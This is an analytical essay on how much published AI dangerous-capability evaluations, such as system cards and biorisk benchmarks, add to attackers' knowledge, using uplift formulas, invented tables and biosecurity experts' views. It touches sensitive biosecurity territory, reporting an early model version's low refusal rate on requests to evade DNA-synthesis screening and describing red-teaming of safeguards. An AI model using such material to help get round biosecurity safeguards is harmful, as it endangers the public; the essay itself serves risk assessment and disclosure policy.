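# How much published AI danger evaluations add to what is already public

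## What evaluation write-ups contain and why their readers matter

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes, academics and independent organisations run them too. Many publish a write-up, which may be a research paper, a set of test questions, an institute's report, or the "system card" that a company issues with a new model. Most leading developers now document their chemical and biological tests in public, according to Reed (2025), which helps to build trust and lets outsiders review the methods. People who want to use AI to cause harm can read the same documents.

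SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a recent example. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside evaluator that tests AI models for biological risk, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's staff tested how well the model answered hard virology questions, whether it could carry out long computer-based biology tasks, and how often it refused hazardous requests. They delivered their final report on 13 November and published a summary on 2 December, with a link to a longer technical report. The summary gives scores and describes each test in a sentence or two. It also discloses that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filter switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as the versions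 with full production safeguards had done from the start.

An organisation in SecureBio's position has to decide whether someone planning an attack could learn anything useful from its report that they could not have found or worked out otherwise. No published study appears to have measured what people gain from reading an evaluation write-up, so any answer has to be inferred from studies of other things.

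Two related questions need separate answers. The first is whether the model itself is dangerous, since a model could give an attacker a great deal of help even if the paper documenting that help gives none. The second is whether publicity makes people want to attack. American concern about bioterrorism, for example, prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

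### Three ways to test a model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, sorts biological evaluations by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give a model and score, usually automatically. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology research, with original photographs and microscope images. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological filter off, got about 61% right on the questions it did not refuse, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Other benchmarks use tasks rather than questions. In one of SecureBio's, the model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. Benchmarks are relatively cheap for the field. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of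 developing one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and evaluators can rerun it on every new model. The same essay acknowledges that nobody understands very well how a benchmark score relates to harm in the world.

In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers in open conversation with the model and follow up on its answers. They look for gaps in the safeguards and for harmful help that a fixed list of questions would miss. SecureBio's virologists did something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra, probing its knowledge and how readily it answered high-risk questions.

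In a human uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other (the control group) only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well each group does the same task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven could use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the web, with AI models blocked. Four people in the first group and five in the second finished the core sequence of tasks, so the mid-2025 models made no detectable difference to completion, though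 the people using them tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

SecureBio considers uplift studies the strongest evidence of the three, but a good one costs millions of dollars, and developers may release stronger models soon after it ends. The design could also be adapted to test write-ups by giving both groups the web and current AI models, since a real attacker has both, and giving only one group the evaluation report.

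### What a write-up may disclose

Two documents give a fairly full picture of what evaluators can put in print. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria that they refined after consulting 23 experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers also covers red-teaming and uplift studies, and sorts each kind of information by how widely evaluators should share it. Taken together, they suggest that a write-up may contain some or all of the following:

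- The research question, such as whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work.
- The threat scenario: who the imagined attacker is, what they are trying to do and where AI might help. McCaslin and colleagues offer a model paragraph about a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier.
- The method. For a benchmark this means the number and format of the questions and how the evaluators marked the answers; for a human study it includes who took part and what training they had.
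- One or more sample questions, often with parts removed. The sample in the STREAM standard leaves out the organism, the trait under study and roughly a thousand words of procedure, so that a reader can see how demanding the question is without seeing the answer.
- The full question set, sometimes with answers. This is common for academic benchmarks and much rarer for tests that deal closely with weapons.
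- Scores, preferably with a human comparison and a statement of what they mean. An evaluator might say in advance, for example, that a result below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill in question.
- How the testers set up the model: the exact version, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools or extra training they used to get the best performance out of it.

Few write-ups contain all of this. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports often leave out so many basic details of method that outsiders cannot judge or repeat the tests. Companies produce these reports on tight commercial schedules, which may be part of the reason.

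Some of the gaps are deliberate. Under its published principles, SecureBio withholds material it judges hazardous, sometimes after consulting academics, civil society and governments, and tells readers whether the missing parts affect its conclusions. It also keeps some questions entirely private and reports results as summary statistics, mainly to stop developers from training a model to pass the test, so withheld material is not necessarily dangerous. Funders can also require a review before publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review all results from a large laboratory study of AI and novices, and that this review would determine whether and when they were published. According to the same update, the release of a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats was awaiting a hazard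 review.

The more closely a benchmark matches a real route to harm, the more policymakers learn from it, and the stronger the case for keeping its questions private. SecureBio treats this as a trade-off that evaluators can soften, but not remove, by sharing questions with outside auditors and describing the method in detail. A count of published benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to how much sensitive material has reached the public, because the most sensitive question sets are the most likely to have been withheld.

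### When true information is a hazard

The usual term for the worry is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false claims, which can also do damage but raise different problems. Because an information hazard is a risk, a document can be one even if nobody ever misuses it.

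Bostrom also distinguishes several ways information can be hazardous, three of which apply to write-ups. Specific data, such as a blueprint, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous without any detail if a capable reader can fill in the rest. Drawing attention to something can be dangerous even when it is already public, because an attacker faces a very large number of possible approaches and gains from learning which ones experts take seriously. This third hazard belongs among the things a write-up might add, because it gives practical help to somebody who already wants to attack by shortening their search. It is easy to confuse with the publicity effect set aside above, in which a headline makes somebody want to attack.

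The definition alone does not settle whether to publish something, because much ordinary biology "may" enable some agent to cause harm, including textbooks that nobody proposes to withdraw. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for making the decision at RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. Before a project starts, its researchers describe any hazardous information they expect to produce, who could exploit it and how severe the harm might be. During the work, they answer further questions, including how new and accessible the information is, and score both the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from one to five. They repeat the exercise before publication. Depending on the result, the framework recommends publishing as normal, publishing without the methods or sensitive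 data, sharing the findings only with people who need them or, in the worst case, not doing the research.

The scores still depend on people's judgement. In an account of one such review, published by the National Academies in Washington, the biosecurity specialist James Diggans said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors may keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. A redaction is therefore fairly weak evidence that the missing passage would have helped anyone.

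### Three kinds of reader

Bostrom's phrase "some agent" doesn't specify who the reader is, and how much a write-up adds may depend on that more than on anything else. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, makes this point about AI models using the image of a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs, in the form of expertise, money, materials or staff, and a model's effect depends on which of the missing rungs it supplies. The same reasoning ought to apply to a report about a model.

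A novice has little or no laboratory or technical training in the relevant field, and usually little money and no suitable place to work. The small group with $15,000 described in the STREAM standard is a fair example. The volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues had similar skills, since most were undergraduates with little experience of biology, but they could use a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would first have to find or build.

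A trained group is an individual or a non-state group with relevant scientific training and modest resources, and may have access to equipment through work. Anthropic evidently regards such people as a present concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, from September 2026, reports that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Non-state groups have also used published science before. Atanda and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader drew on articles in Western medical and scientific journals for a weapons programme, and that the group used them to set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it intended.

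A state programme has professional staff, dedicated facilities, a government budget and its own secret research. It can pay specialists to test what an AI model can do.

Readers with more skill and resources are better able to use a piece of information, but they are also more likely to have it already. Lewis and colleagues describe both effects. The same fact can be hazardous if a rogue state learns it and harmless if the reader is a would-be bioterrorist who lacks the money, equipment or practical know-how to act on it. But they argue that if the main worry is a few sophisticated adversaries, information that is easy to discover can circulate widely, since those adversaries probably know it or soon will. Publicising even an easy insight can be risky when the worry is a large number of unsophisticated adversaries, because many of them would never have reached it alone.

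Suppose a write-up mentions that current models give reliable advice on one laboratory technique. A novice may not know what the technique is for, and a state programme already has people who have used it for years. But the sentence might save some time for a trained group stuck at that step.

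## How to define what a publication adds

The trained group in that example had some chance of success before anybody published the write-up, and a slightly better chance after reading it. The gap between the two is what the write-up added. For an actor of type i (a novice, say, or a trained group), it is

uᵢ = pᵢ(B + w) − pᵢ(B)

where pᵢ is the chance that an actor of that type succeeds, w is the write-up, and B is the baseline, meaning everything the actor could obtain and use without the write-up. The usual name for a quantity like uᵢ is counterfactual uplift. If a trained group would succeed 10% of the time with the baseline alone and 12% of the time with the write-up as well, the uplift is two percentage points.

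Uplift depends heavily on what B includes. B now has to include AI models, so help that an attacker could get by asking a current model doesn't count as an addition. B is also limited to what the attacker "could obtain and use", which is a stricter condition than being public. A fact in an obscure thesis is public, but it lies outside a novice's baseline if the novice would never find the thesis, or would read it without seeing which fact mattered. Two attackers with the same internet connection can therefore have different baselines. For the same reason, a pointer to the right public source or approach can have positive uplift even if it contains no new science. Lewis and colleagues similarly suggest that information should count as high-risk only if it provides a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available, but "widely available" doesn't specify whether a particular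 attacker would have obtained it.

Uplift can also be zero or negative. A write-up might lead an attacker to try a method that doesn't work, or prompt a developer to fix the weakness it describes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on people using AI, notes that the word "uplift" suggests an improvement, whereas a "treatment effect" in an ordinary trial can be positive or negative. The quantity uᵢ is a treatment effect, so it can also be either.

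Some write-ups might only save attackers time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a way to measure this. It models an attacker's chance of success as depending on the time they invest, and averages over how long different attackers keep going. If a write-up saves a month of searching, an attacker who gives up after six months has the chance of success that used to take seven. The saved month matters a lot if attackers tend to break through around that point in their work, and very little if they are stuck on something else.

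### Ratios, differences and numbers of people

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the performance of people who have an AI model by that of people who don't. A ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. In the paper's survey of earlier studies, the ratios run from 0.94, in a trial with 15 teams, to 2.5, in Anthropic's test of its model Claude Opus 4. When the unaided group has no chance of success, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

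The ratio of the new chance of success to the old one is a reasonable flag but a poor measure of the size of the increase. It is infinite whether the chance rises from zero to one in a billion or from zero to one in two. It can also mislead when the starting chance is small but not zero. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a write-up raises it to ten in a million. The ratio is 10, but the expected number of successes rises by only 0.009. Now suppose the chance for each of ten trained groups rises from 20% to 25%. The ratio is only 1.25, but the expected number of successes rises by 0.5, more than fifty times as much as for the novices.

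For this reason, some studies measure the gain as a difference rather than a ratio. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe how a team at Amazon and outside specialists tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They count a gain as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, which is ten percentage points for a success rate. This rule excludes small gains that look huge as ratios because the baseline is tiny, but it could also exclude a small gain that a very large number of people share.

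To deal with both problems, the uplift has to go into a sum over all the types of actor:

expected added harm = Σᵢ Nᵢ × rᵢ × uᵢ × Dᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of actors of type i who will make an attempt in a given period, rᵢ is the chance that one of them reads the write-up, uᵢ is the uplift for those who read it, and Dᵢ is the harm if they succeed. "Reading" should probably include learning its contents second-hand, for instance from an AI model that finds the write-up during a web search.

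*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) uses nearly the same product. It multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, then compares the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports on nine models of cyberattacks. Seven gave a higher total risk with AI than without, and all four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios. The simpler calculation given earlier allows only the chance of success to change. If a write-up might also lead attackers to try more often or choose a more damaging method, an evaluator should calculate the difference in total expected harm with and without it.

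Righetti's (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* show how much the choice of measure can matter. The paper considers a hypothetical future AI model that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning, but the same arithmetic applies to a publication. Righetti estimates that the people in the world with enough money to try include about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. The table gives Righetti's rough estimates of the share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory. The last two columns multiply these figures by Righetti's baseline estimates that 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 people per million in the three groups, respectively, would try in a given year.

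| Group | Able now | Able with the AI coach | Ratio | Difference | Extra people able | Extra capable attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 30,000 | 0.009 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | 2 million | 0.06 |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 1.8 million | 0.018 |

People with doctorates gain the most when the gain is measured as a difference and the least when it is measured as a ratio. After accounting for the number of people in each group and their willingness to try, the graduates make about two-thirds of the extra attempts. The ten-point rule would exclude the third group, although 1.8 million of its members become able to do something they couldn't do before. A cut-off at a ratio of five, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, would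 exclude people with doctorates.

None of these figures is precise. Righetti puts the current yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, so the top of the range is seventy times the bottom. The calculation is more useful for finding out which inputs matter than for producing a number to base a decision on.

### Model uplift is a different quantity

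Nearly all published figures for "uplift" are about access to an AI model. If L stands for everything people can read and M for the model, an uplift study estimates

model uplift = p(L + M) − p(L)

Here the reading matter stays the same and access to the model varies. For a write-up it is the other way round:

uplift from the write-up = p(L + M + w) − p(L + M)

How much a publication helps attackers can be unrelated to how much the model it evaluates helps them. If a model raises people's success rate on some task from 5% to 40%, a paper reporting that result may add nothing, because anyone with the model already has the 40% chance. Conversely, a write-up of a model that is useless to attackers might help them if it contains a careful expert account of which steps are hard and why. A model's score in a system card is therefore not evidence of whether the system card itself is dangerous.

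People use "uplift" loosely, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several conflicting uses. A RAND paper applies the word to any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI institute uses it only for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. Baselines differ as well. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary search engine, which is a sensible baseline for measuring what a model adds to public tools but too weak for measuring what a write-up adds, because its readers also have AI models.

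### Having the knowledge anyway, and being able to use it

Estimating uᵢ directly is hard, so it helps to break it into parts. The most useful attempt is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which came out of a debate about publishing AI research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied that anyone who wanted such a model could build one, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and released a version to prove it. The paper sets out what would have to be true for arguments like the critics' to work.

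On the attacker's side they name two factors. One is counterfactual possession, which means that the attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. This can happen by three routes:

- Independent discovery. The attacker works it out, which depends on how much expertise and money attackers have.
- Sharing among attackers. One of them works it out and passes it on, so a single capable attacker can supply many others.
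- Publication by somebody else. Another research group is about to publish the same result, or earlier papers already contain most of it.

The students at Brown showed that people outside a large company could rebuild GPT-2. That is some evidence that capable attackers could have done so, but not that every attacker could. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning as if all actors were as capable as the most capable ones, such as states. They also have a reservation about the third route, because they would rather judge a policy for a whole field than one paper at a time.

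The other factor is absorption capacity, the attacker's ability to absorb and apply what they read. It depends partly on whether attackers will come across the research and understand it, which varies with how much the authors disclose, where they publish and how clearly they write. It also depends on sufficiency. Some publications contain everything a person needs to cause harm, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge. Finally, it depends on transferability, or how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system whose published design helps people evade it. Transferability is especially relevant to evaluation write-ups, because evaluators write them for people trying to prevent harm.

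The two factors match the two effects of skill that Lewis and colleagues described. More capable attackers are better able to apply published knowledge, but they are also more likely to discover it without the publication. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are good enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

Which attackers fall in the zone depends on the kind of knowledge published. In the "Einstein" case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Hardly any attacker could have made it alone, so the zone extends up to include even the most capable attackers. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for an unskilled hacker who runs other people's programs, the publication includes something that works with almost no expertise, so the zone extends down to beginners. One publication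 can have several zones. With a paper on a new AI system, the scientific insight may help strong teams that couldn't quite have reached it, the code helps weaker teams that couldn't have written it from the paper, and the trained model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train their own.

Their framework also covers defenders, whose gain depends on whether they already knew about the problem and whether they can use the information. It also depends on how many people start working on a solution after the disclosure, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. These conditions are often favourable for a software flaw, since a programmer can write a patch within weeks and computers can install it automatically. They are much less favourable for a virus that resists vaccination. A full assessment of whether to publish has to weigh defenders' gains, but they enter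 uᵢ only where defenders act on the write-up in time to lower an attacker's chance of success.

### An invented example

A little arithmetic makes the Goldilocks zone easier to examine. Let c be the chance that an actor would have had a piece of knowledge anyway, and a the chance that the actor could apply it. Publication makes a difference only to an actor who would otherwise have lacked the knowledge and is able to apply it, so the chance that it helps a given reader is

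(1 − c) × a

Every number in the following table is invented. In the top row, novices would have had the knowledge 20% of the time, trained groups 50% and state programmes 98%. Their chances of being able to apply it are 2%, 40% and 95%, respectively. The other rows change one or more of these inputs.

| Invented case | Novices | Trained groups | State programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 |
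| Nobody could have found it alone | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Anyone can apply it | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 |
| Trained groups would nearly always have found it | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 |
| AI models help people both to find it and to apply it | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 |

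With the starting values, the trained group, in the middle, is more than ten times as likely to benefit as either of the others. In the second row, the Einstein case, the gain rises from each group to the next, and states gain the most. In the third row, the script kiddie case, the order reverses and states gain the least.

A sceptic about information hazards would choose the fourth row. It changes only the chance that a trained group would have found the knowledge anyway, from 50% to 95%. The hump almost disappears, and nobody gains much. So trained groups' skill is not enough reason to worry about them without some reason to think they would often have missed the knowledge.

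AI models affect both inputs, as assumed in the last row. A model that explains a technique to anyone who asks makes it more likely that attackers would have had the knowledge without the write-up, which lowers the benefit of publication. The same model can help a beginner act on a passage that would once have been too difficult, which raises the benefit. With these numbers, novices gain more from the write-up than before and trained groups gain less, but the result depends on the numbers chosen.

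There is a general condition behind all this. Suppose that c and a both rise smoothly with an actor's capability. At the top of the hump,

a′ / a = c′ / (1 − c)

where the dashes mark how fast each quantity rises with capability. Below that point, extra skill mostly makes people better at using the knowledge, and above it, extra skill mostly makes them likelier to have had it already. A hump in the middle therefore requires the ability to use a piece of knowledge to arrive well before the ability to find it. That seems plausible for much of laboratory science, where following a method is usually easier than inventing it. It is less obvious for something that a competent person could look up in an afternoon.

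The product treats c and a as independent within each group, but the people who would have missed a fact are probably also worse at using it, so a should be the chance among those people only. Getting the uplift uᵢ also requires multiplying the product by how much the knowledge raises the chance of a successful attack. That increase may be very small if the group is still likely to fail at five other steps. The figures are also per reader. The trained group's 0.20 is 12.5 times the novices' 0.016, so if more than 12.5 times as many novices read the write-up and everything else is equal, novices contribute more to the total.

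### An experiment that would measure it

Researchers could replace the invented numbers with measurements. They would give people a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and randomly assign them to read the baseline alone, the baseline plus a write-up, or the baseline plus an ordinary review article on the same subject. Half the people in each group would also have access to a current AI model.

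Among people with the AI model, the difference between the write-up group and the baseline group is the counterfactual uplift a real attacker would get from the write-up today. The review article serves as a control, because people given any relevant document may do better than people left to search. If the article helps as much as the write-up, the benefit comes from having a decent summary, not from anything specific to an evaluation. Comparing these results with those of the groups without AI shows whether the model makes the write-up redundant or easier to use.

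The write-up would have to suit the harmless task, so researchers could first run an ordinary evaluation of an AI model on that task and describe it in about as much detail as a real system card. They would then need to keep the description off the internet so that people in the other groups couldn't find it. Enforcing the AI conditions is harder because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, search engines now include AI, and people in a control group can use commercial models at home after the day's session. They also warn that participants who know one another may share what they have learned, and that incentives may strongly affect how well people do. A real attacker presumably cares a lot about succeeding, so researchers would need to pay participants well for success.

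Success on a harmless task might still be a poor predictor of success on a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by features such as complexity, required expertise and duration, then checking that results on one task predict results on others with similar features. This would help, but nobody can check the prediction against the dangerous task itself.

In Gupta and colleagues' study, some participants planned with the model from the start, while others made a plan without it and then used it to revise. How much a write-up helps might also depend on when someone reads it. A beginner may get nothing from it on the first day, while someone who has been failing at one step for a month may know exactly which paragraph to look for.

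The main obstacle is the number of people. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the group without AI finished the core tasks. Suppose a write-up doubled that to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual two-sided 5% test, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.066, p₂ is 0.132 and p̄ is their average, 0.099. The answer is about 320. Six groups of that size come to 1,920 people, more than twelve times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the rate they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

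Other reasonable choices would require more people. If the write-up raised the success rate by half instead of doubling it, each group would need about 1,090 people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detection, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This raises the number needed to detect a doubling from 320 to about 530 per group. Testing whether AI changes the effect of the write-up would take roughly twice as many people in each group for an effect of the same size, because that comparison is a difference between two differences and picks up chance variation from four groups instead of two.

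Sceptics and worriers are both short of evidence, but the sceptics' claim that a write-up adds almost nothing would be the hardest of all to establish by experiment. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will usually miss a difference even if one exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the true difference is within that limit. With a base rate of 6.6% and a limit of two percentage points either way, such a test needs about 2,640 people per group for an 80% chance of success, even if the write-up really has no effect.

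Some researchers don't think uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study in which volunteers followed a test procedure, and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for such studies. It favours a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, partly because nobody was waiting for the results to make a "go/no-go" decision. A small study of this kind could be quite informative about write-ups, because researchers could watch which passages people return to and whether anyone changes plan after reading one. But an evaluator who is about to publish does face a yes-or-no decision, at least about individual passages, and observation alone won't show how large the effect is.

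Researchers would learn more from each participant by scoring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues also did, or by choosing participants who succeed more often. If a write-up raised the success rate of trained scientists from 30% to 50%, about 93 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. But trained scientists with eight weeks free are much harder to recruit than undergraduates, and state weapons programmes would not take part.

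## The argument that evaluation reports add almost nothing

An experiment large enough to show that write-ups have no effect would be very expensive, so people who think they have none mostly rely on an argument instead. Nobody seems to have set it out in full for AI evaluations. Pieced together from the views of biosecurity experts, scientists and AI researchers, the strongest version goes roughly like this:

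1. Everything in a write-up that could help an attacker is already in the scientific literature, or an attacker could get it from an AI model.
2. Anyone able to act on this information would find it there.
3. Anyone unable to find it there is also unable to act on it.
4. The hard parts of an attack are getting materials, learning practical skills and keeping the work secret, and a write-up supplies none of these.

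Conclusion: the counterfactual uplift is negligible for every kind of attacker.

Premises 2 and 3 form a dilemma. Any would-be attacker who is skilled enough to use the information already has it or soon will, and reading it won't help one who isn't. The argument is appealing because it seems to work without any knowledge of who the attackers are. If it is right, the Goldilocks zone, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, is empty.

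### Where the dilemma can fail

The two halves of the dilemma are nearly the same claim. If everybody who can use a fact would find it, then anyone who can't find it can't use it. So premise 3 adds no independent support to premise 2, and the dilemma fails if some people could use a fact but would not have found it. For instance, a trained technician might be able to follow a difficult method but never have thought to look for it.

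Both premises can be mostly true while a write-up still makes a noticeable difference, so it isn't enough for a sceptic to reply that the premises are only generalisations and that a few exceptions are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 would-be attackers read a write-up containing one useful fact and divide as follows.

| | Would have found the fact anyway | Would not have found it |
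|---|---|---|
| Able to act on it | 40 | 10 |
| Unable to act on it | 100 | 850 |

Of the 860 people who would not have found the fact, 850 couldn't have used it, so premise 3 is right about 99% of the time. Premise 2 is right for 40 of the 50 people able to act, or 80%. Yet the write-up raises the number of people who both have the fact and can use it from 40 to 50, an increase of 25%. Evidence that nearly all novices are incapable describes only the bottom row of the table. The effect of the write-up depends on how many people in the top row would have found the fact anyway, and they are a much smaller group that researchers rarely study.

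Premise 4 supports the argument separately, since even a write-up full of new information would be useless to someone who could never get the materials. But it is less decisive if the other obstacles are hard rather than impossible to overcome. If one in 100 of the people who have the fact and can use it would also overcome everything else, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which is small in absolute terms but still an increase of a quarter.

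### What biosecurity experts think

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked more than a dozen biosecurity experts how to handle hazardous information, and published eleven of their replies in *Anonymous answers*. The question was about biology in general, not AI evaluations. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established, so the replies are a good guide to the arguments specialists make, but not to how many specialists accept each one.

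Expert 9 states this dilemma almost exactly. An adversary who can exploit advances in biotechnology is "probably smart enough to read and understand the relevant literature", so mentioning a theoretical possibility gives them no new idea. Someone without the knowledge or skills might get a new idea, but Expert 9 thinks they couldn't use it, "or it'll be very hard for them". The last phrase leaves room for exceptions. Someone smart enough to understand a paper may also well never come across it. And Expert 9 is defending the mention of a theoretical possibility, whereas some evaluation write-ups contain sample questions and specialists' comments on a model's answers.

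Expert 5 thinks building a weapon in a garage would take more like two years, cost a great deal and probably end in the attacker getting caught, and considers stories of doing it in two months exciting but wrong. Virologists need decades of specialised training to learn to work with a single family of viruses. Expert 5 accepts that the literature contains information that would help with some of the steps, but argues that large practical obstacles would remain. Expert 5 also expects honest accounts of the difficulty to put lone attackers off. If so, a write-up describing how often volunteers failed might reduce the number of attempts, though it could also help someone who isn't put off.

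Two other experts give the argument some support. Expert 3 says that people independently rediscover knowledge all the time, which makes it more likely that capable attackers would find what they need. Expert 4 suspects that much of the concern may be overblown if malicious people don't try very hard, but has no good numbers on whether they do. Attackers who make little effort are less likely to succeed, but they are also less likely to have searched the literature, so they may gain more from somebody else's summary.

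On the other side, Expert 1 thinks that "we underestimate bad actors" and wants public discussion of biological threats to leave out recipes, step-by-step descriptions and very specific ideas. Expert 1 also recalls a 2004 report from the US National Academies, which recommended making genetic sequence data on pathogens public because the benefit to research outweighed the risk. Expert 1 thinks this is no longer true, because DNA synthesis has become more accessible. This example raises a problem for premise 4, because the published sequences are the same as in 2004 but one of the obstacles to using them has shrunk. A write-up that is harmless today because laboratory work is hard could become more useful as the work gets easier, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

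Expert 8 complains about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it, and would rather they left that as "an exercise for the reader". The science in such cases is already public, so premise 1 largely holds. But the complaint makes sense only if some readers could use the explanation but wouldn't have worked it out from the original paper. Expert 8 adds that much of what people keep quiet in this field is diplomatically sensitive rather than dangerous.

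Expert 11 worries about even acknowledging that some kind of harm is possible, and points out that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Much of this worry is that publicity could inspire new attackers, which is a separate question. But the bomb example also applies to people who are already trying, since knowing that a goal is achievable makes it easier to justify years of work. It probably applies less to write-ups about kinds of weapon whose possibility has been public for decades.

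In online debates about catastrophic risk, some people go further than any of these experts and argue that so many dangerous genomes and methods are already in print that one more publication can hardly make things worse. Their opponents reply that information should count as new if a poorly informed attacker would not have known it, even if a specialist would. Another problem with the argument is that an attacker can read ten relevant papers but not ten thousand, so a sentence identifying which paper matters may become more valuable as the literature grows.

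### Sceptics about AI evaluation reports in particular

Few people have made the sceptical argument specifically about AI evaluation reports. Ho and Berg (2025) come closest in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies' biological evaluations for the research organisation Epoch AI. They concluded that system cards often omit important details that are unlikely to be hazardous. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, for example, the company's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the performance of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. That makes the threshold 125%, and Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell what it meant. Publishing the range would probably not help an attacker. Ho and Berg don't object to all withholding, though. They think there is probably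 some good reason to keep details such as the marking scheme secret, because these could reveal a model's specific dangerous capabilities.

The AI industry takes a similarly limited position. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), publishing the research question, the general scientific field and an outline of the methods poses "minimal information or attention hazards". This seems right, but the claim covers only the least detailed tier of reporting.

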